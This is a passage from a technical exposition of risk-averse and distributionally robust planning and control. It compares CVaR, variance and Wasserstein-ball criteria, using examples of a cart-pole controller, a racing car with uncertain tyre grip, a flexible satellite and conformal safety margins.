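At λ = 0.05, the factor for plan A's large cost is 10.8, which raises its probability from 2% to 21.6%. The expected cost becomes 25.6, and subtracting the charge of 9.8 gives the plan's score of 15.8. For plan D's rare gain of 92, however, the factor is −8.8, which would make the gain's probability negative, so the result is not a distribution. The interpretation of the variance penalty as protection against model error therefore fails for exactly those plans on which the penalty is not monotone.

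A designer who distrusts the modelled tail cannot reduce dependence on it by replacing CVaR with variance, even though variance uses all the outcomes. Three errors in the model of plan A illustrate this.

| Model of plan A's large cost | Expected cost | Variance | CVaR, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 104 with probability 2% | 6 | 196 | 44 |
| Probability too low: 104 with probability 1% | 5 | 99 | 24 |
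| Size too small: 54 with probability 2% | 5 | 49 | 24 |
| Missing | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Halving the probability of the large cost roughly halves the variance, and it halves the amount by which the CVaR exceeds the usual cost of 4. Halving the gap between the large cost and the usual cost has the same effect on the CVaR but divides the variance by four. If the large cost is missing from the model, it affects neither the variance nor the CVaR.

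### Choosing the set of distributions

Distributionally robust planning makes the protection explicit. The designer chooses a set of distributions that might be true, and the planner minimizes the highest expected cost over the set:

minimize over plans: max over Q in the set of E_Q[Z]

Every coherent risk measure can be written as the worst-case expected cost over a set of probability distributions. With CVaR, the designer's choice of α determines the set, whereas in distributionally robust planning the designer can shape the set to match what is unknown. A set with one distribution gives risk-neutral planning, and a set with every possible distribution gives worst-case planning. Sopasakis and colleagues describe risk-averse MPC as unifying the two in this sense.

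One option is a set of parameter values, which Li and colleagues use in their Bayesian controller. The controller averages over the noise but plans for the worst parameter values in a credible region, a set that contains the true values with a chosen probability given the data so far. The region shrinks as data arrive, and the controller adopts a new region only if it lies inside the old one. To make dynamic programming possible, the controller lets the worst parameter values differ from step to step, which is more cautious than assuming one fixed unknown value.

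They tested the controller on a simulated cart that had to swing up a pole of unknown mass and length and balance it. The controller planned five steps of 0.05 seconds ahead, tracked the unknown values with 1,000 weighted guesses, and used a 90% credible region. They compared it with three others over 50 runs of 100 steps:

- A nominal controller that planned with the average of the current guesses had higher costs and more variable results.
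- A stochastic controller that minimized the expected cost over the guesses performed about as well as the nominal one.
- A worst-case controller with a fixed range of parameters broke the limit on the pole's angle least often, but had the highest cost and the largest tracking error.

The Bayesian controller had the lowest cost and tracking error, and broke the limit less often than the nominal and stochastic controllers. The worst-case controller ended with much poorer estimates of the mass and length, because its cautious movements produced little information about them. The stability proof for the Bayesian controller assumes that the data are informative enough to identify the true parameters, but how informative they are depends partly on the controller's actions. A 90% region leaves out the least plausible 10% of the belief, however high the cost would be under those values.

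Another option is a Wasserstein ball, which contains every distribution within a given distance of an estimated one. In the simplest version, the distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. Moving 1% of plan B's probability from a cost of 10 to a cost of 1,000 is an average move of 9.9, so a ball of radius 9.9 includes a 1% chance of a cost of 1,000 even though the model gives that cost probability zero. But if the designer uses the same radius for the cost distribution of every plan, each plan's worst expected cost is 9.9 above its estimated expected cost, and the ranking stays the same. The ball affects decisions only when plans differ in their sensitivity to the error, or when the planner has a constraint to satisfy.

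Urkmez and Heshmati-Alamdari (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Data-Driven Predictive Control for Stochastic LTI Systems*, use such a ball for linear systems with unknown dynamics and noise. Their controller fits a predictor to one recorded trajectory by least squares and centers the ball on the distribution of the prediction errors. It minimizes the worst-case expected cost over the ball and requires the CVaR of the constraint violation to be at most zero for every distribution in it. If the violation changes by at most L per unit change in output, a ball of radius ε tightens this constraint by Lε/α. Allowing for a model error of size ε therefore tightens the constraint by 5Lε at α = 0.2 and by 20Lε at α = 0.05.

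The simulations used a system with two state variables, 200 recorded steps and 50 repetitions. In the first test, the target output was zero, which was also the lowest output allowed, so any noise could cause a violation. A controller using the plain least-squares prediction violated the limit 20.96% of the time, at an average cost of 0.2615. An established method that plans directly from the recorded data violated it 17.80% of the time, at a cost of 0.3276. The robust controller kept the violation rate within α for every tested α from 0.1 to 0.9 and every radius from 0.00001 to 1. Larger radii led to fewer violations and higher costs.

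Robustness made almost no difference when the task was to follow a reference signal. With quadratic costs and zero-mean noise, the average cost was 0.3065 for the robust controller and 0.3062 for the plain one, as certainty equivalence would suggest. With a noise mean of 0.05, the robust controller's cost was 2.6% lower (0.2558 against 0.2627) because its recorded errors reflected the bias. A risk-neutral planner could use the same errors to correct the bias, so this is weak evidence for the robust criterion. The theory also gives a radius that guarantees that the constraint holds with high probability, but this radius can be too conservative in practice, so Urkmez and Heshmati-Alamdari tuned the radii by hand.

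### A racing car with unknown grip

A racing driver wants to go as fast as the tyres allow, so a model that overestimates their grip can send the car off the track. Lew, Greiff and colleagues (*Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control for Racing in Adverse Conditions*, 2024) developed a controller for this problem at the Toyota Research Institute and tested it on a full-size Lexus LC 500.

The controller plans with a set of sampled vehicle models that have different tyre parameters. A CVaR constraint, which the controller approximates from these samples, makes it risk-averse. If α is at most one divided by the number of samples, every sampled model must satisfy the constraint. Parallel processing on a graphics card speeds up the computation.

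Grip tends to persist from one step to the next, so a planner should not treat it as independent noise. Suppose a corner takes 20 steps and has a 20% chance of being slippery. If the planner redrew the grip at every step, each simulated car would slip for about four steps and recover in between, and almost none would slip through the whole corner. If it drew the grip once for each car, the whole corner would be slippery for one car in five.

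In the experiments, the risk-averse controller drove reliably, while a controller that planned with a single vehicle model could lose control of the car in adverse road conditions. This evidence is valuable because it comes from a real car, but it doesn't isolate the effect of CVaR, since the risk-averse controller also used several models. A controller that averaged its costs over the same models might also have driven more carefully.

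### A satellite controller that tolerates a bad worst case

*Robust H∞ control under stochastic requirements* (Kassarian, Sanfedino and colleagues, 2025) uses CVaR to make a controller less cautious. Conventional robust design minimizes the worst result over all possible parameter values, even if the worst combination is extremely unlikely. The paper instead minimizes the average result over the worst 5% of combinations.

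Their test case is a controller that points a flexible satellite. The satellite has 43 uncertain mechanical properties, and the designer can adjust 72 controller settings. There are three requirements, and smaller values are better for each:

1. Sensor noise should cause as little variation as possible in the commands to the actuators.
2. The system should keep a safe distance from instability, which corresponds to a value of at most 1.
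3. The satellite should follow its target direction quickly enough, which also corresponds to a value of at most 1.

The worst-case design applies the two limits to every possible satellite, and the CVaR design applies them to the average of the worst 5%. Both designs must be stable for all parameter values. In the table, "nominal" means every uncertain property has its central value.

| Requirement | Design | Nominal | Mean | VaR, α = 0.05 | CVaR, α = 0.05 | Worst |
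|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Actuator variation | Worst-case | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| 1. Actuator variation | CVaR | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 2. Stability margin | Worst-case | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 2. Stability margin | CVaR | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 2.05 |
| 3. Pointing speed | Worst-case | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3. Pointing speed | CVaR | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

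The CVaR design reduces actuator variation by about 30% on every measure, including the worst case. But the worst value for the stability requirement rises from 0.93 to 2.05, which leaves less than half the margin the designer wanted. Satellites with values near 2.05 are very rare. The highest value among 10,000 random samples was 1.58, so we can be 99.99% confident that at least 99.9% of satellites lie below that value.

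Each combination of properties is in effect a separate model, and the first requirement measures an average over sensor noise within each model. The design therefore applies CVaR to the models' averages, the same criterion that led to the choice of the level crossing in the delivery example. But an operator launches one satellite with one fixed set of properties, so a poor stability margin would last for its whole mission. Whether a 30% improvement justifies this small risk depends on what the operator would lose if the margin were poor.

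The CVaR design also needs the probability distribution of each property, whereas the worst-case design needs only its range. Kassarian and colleagues assume that the distributions are known exactly, and suggest distributionally robust control when they are not. If the rare combinations were ten times as likely as assumed, the worst-case guarantees would be unaffected, but the CVaR limits might fail.

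### Whether to trust the tail

The tail of a model is usually estimated from little data, which is a serious objection to criteria that depend on it. Ni and Lai (2026) point out in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* that an error concentrated on tail trajectories can count up to 1/α times as much under CVaR as under expected cost. They study a learner that infers its objective from human comparisons, some of which an adversary has falsified. In their bound on the learner's accumulated losses, the part due to ordinary sampling error scales as 1/√α and the part due to falsified comparisons as 1/α. At α = 0.05, these factors are about 4.5 and 20.

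Suppose an operator has run plan A 300 times without incurring the large cost. At 95% confidence, the probability of that cost could still be as high as 1%. A risk-neutral planner prefers A to B whenever the probability is below 6%, so these runs are enough for it to choose A. A CVaR planner at α = 0.05 prefers A only if the probability is below 0.3%, and establishing that would take about 1,000 runs without the large cost.

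However, the risk-neutral planner's choice is secure only because the loss is moderate. If the large cost were 10,004, even the risk-neutral choice would require the event's probability to be below 0.06%, and establishing that would take about 5,000 runs without the event. Leaving the event out of the model is not neutral either, because it assumes a probability of zero, which 300 runs do not support. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a precise CVaR calculated from a fitted tail, but not to minimize expected cost under the same model. It makes more sense to widen the safety margin when data are scarce.

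Eom and Ersal (2026), in *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control*, set a safety margin without assuming a distribution for the prediction errors. They warn that a planner with the wrong distribution can make dangerous decisions even if it is very risk-averse. Their method compares recorded predictions of an obstacle's position with where it actually was and finds the smallest margin that keeps the risk of the remaining error below a limit. To calculate this risk, it adds one imaginary error of the largest possible size to the tail. For CVaR with n recorded errors, this error makes up about 1/(αn + 1) of the tail. At α = 0.05, that is a sixth with 100 recorded errors and 2% with 1,000, so the margin is wider when there are fewer data.

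In simulations of a vehicle avoiding obstacles, the controller was safer than an ordinary risk-averse one when the assumed distribution was wrong, and it computed its plans faster. The guarantee holds only if the error has a known upper limit and future errors resemble the recorded ones. Errors recorded on dry roads do not include those that occur on ice, so the designer has to add these from engineering knowledge, for example by including models with low friction.
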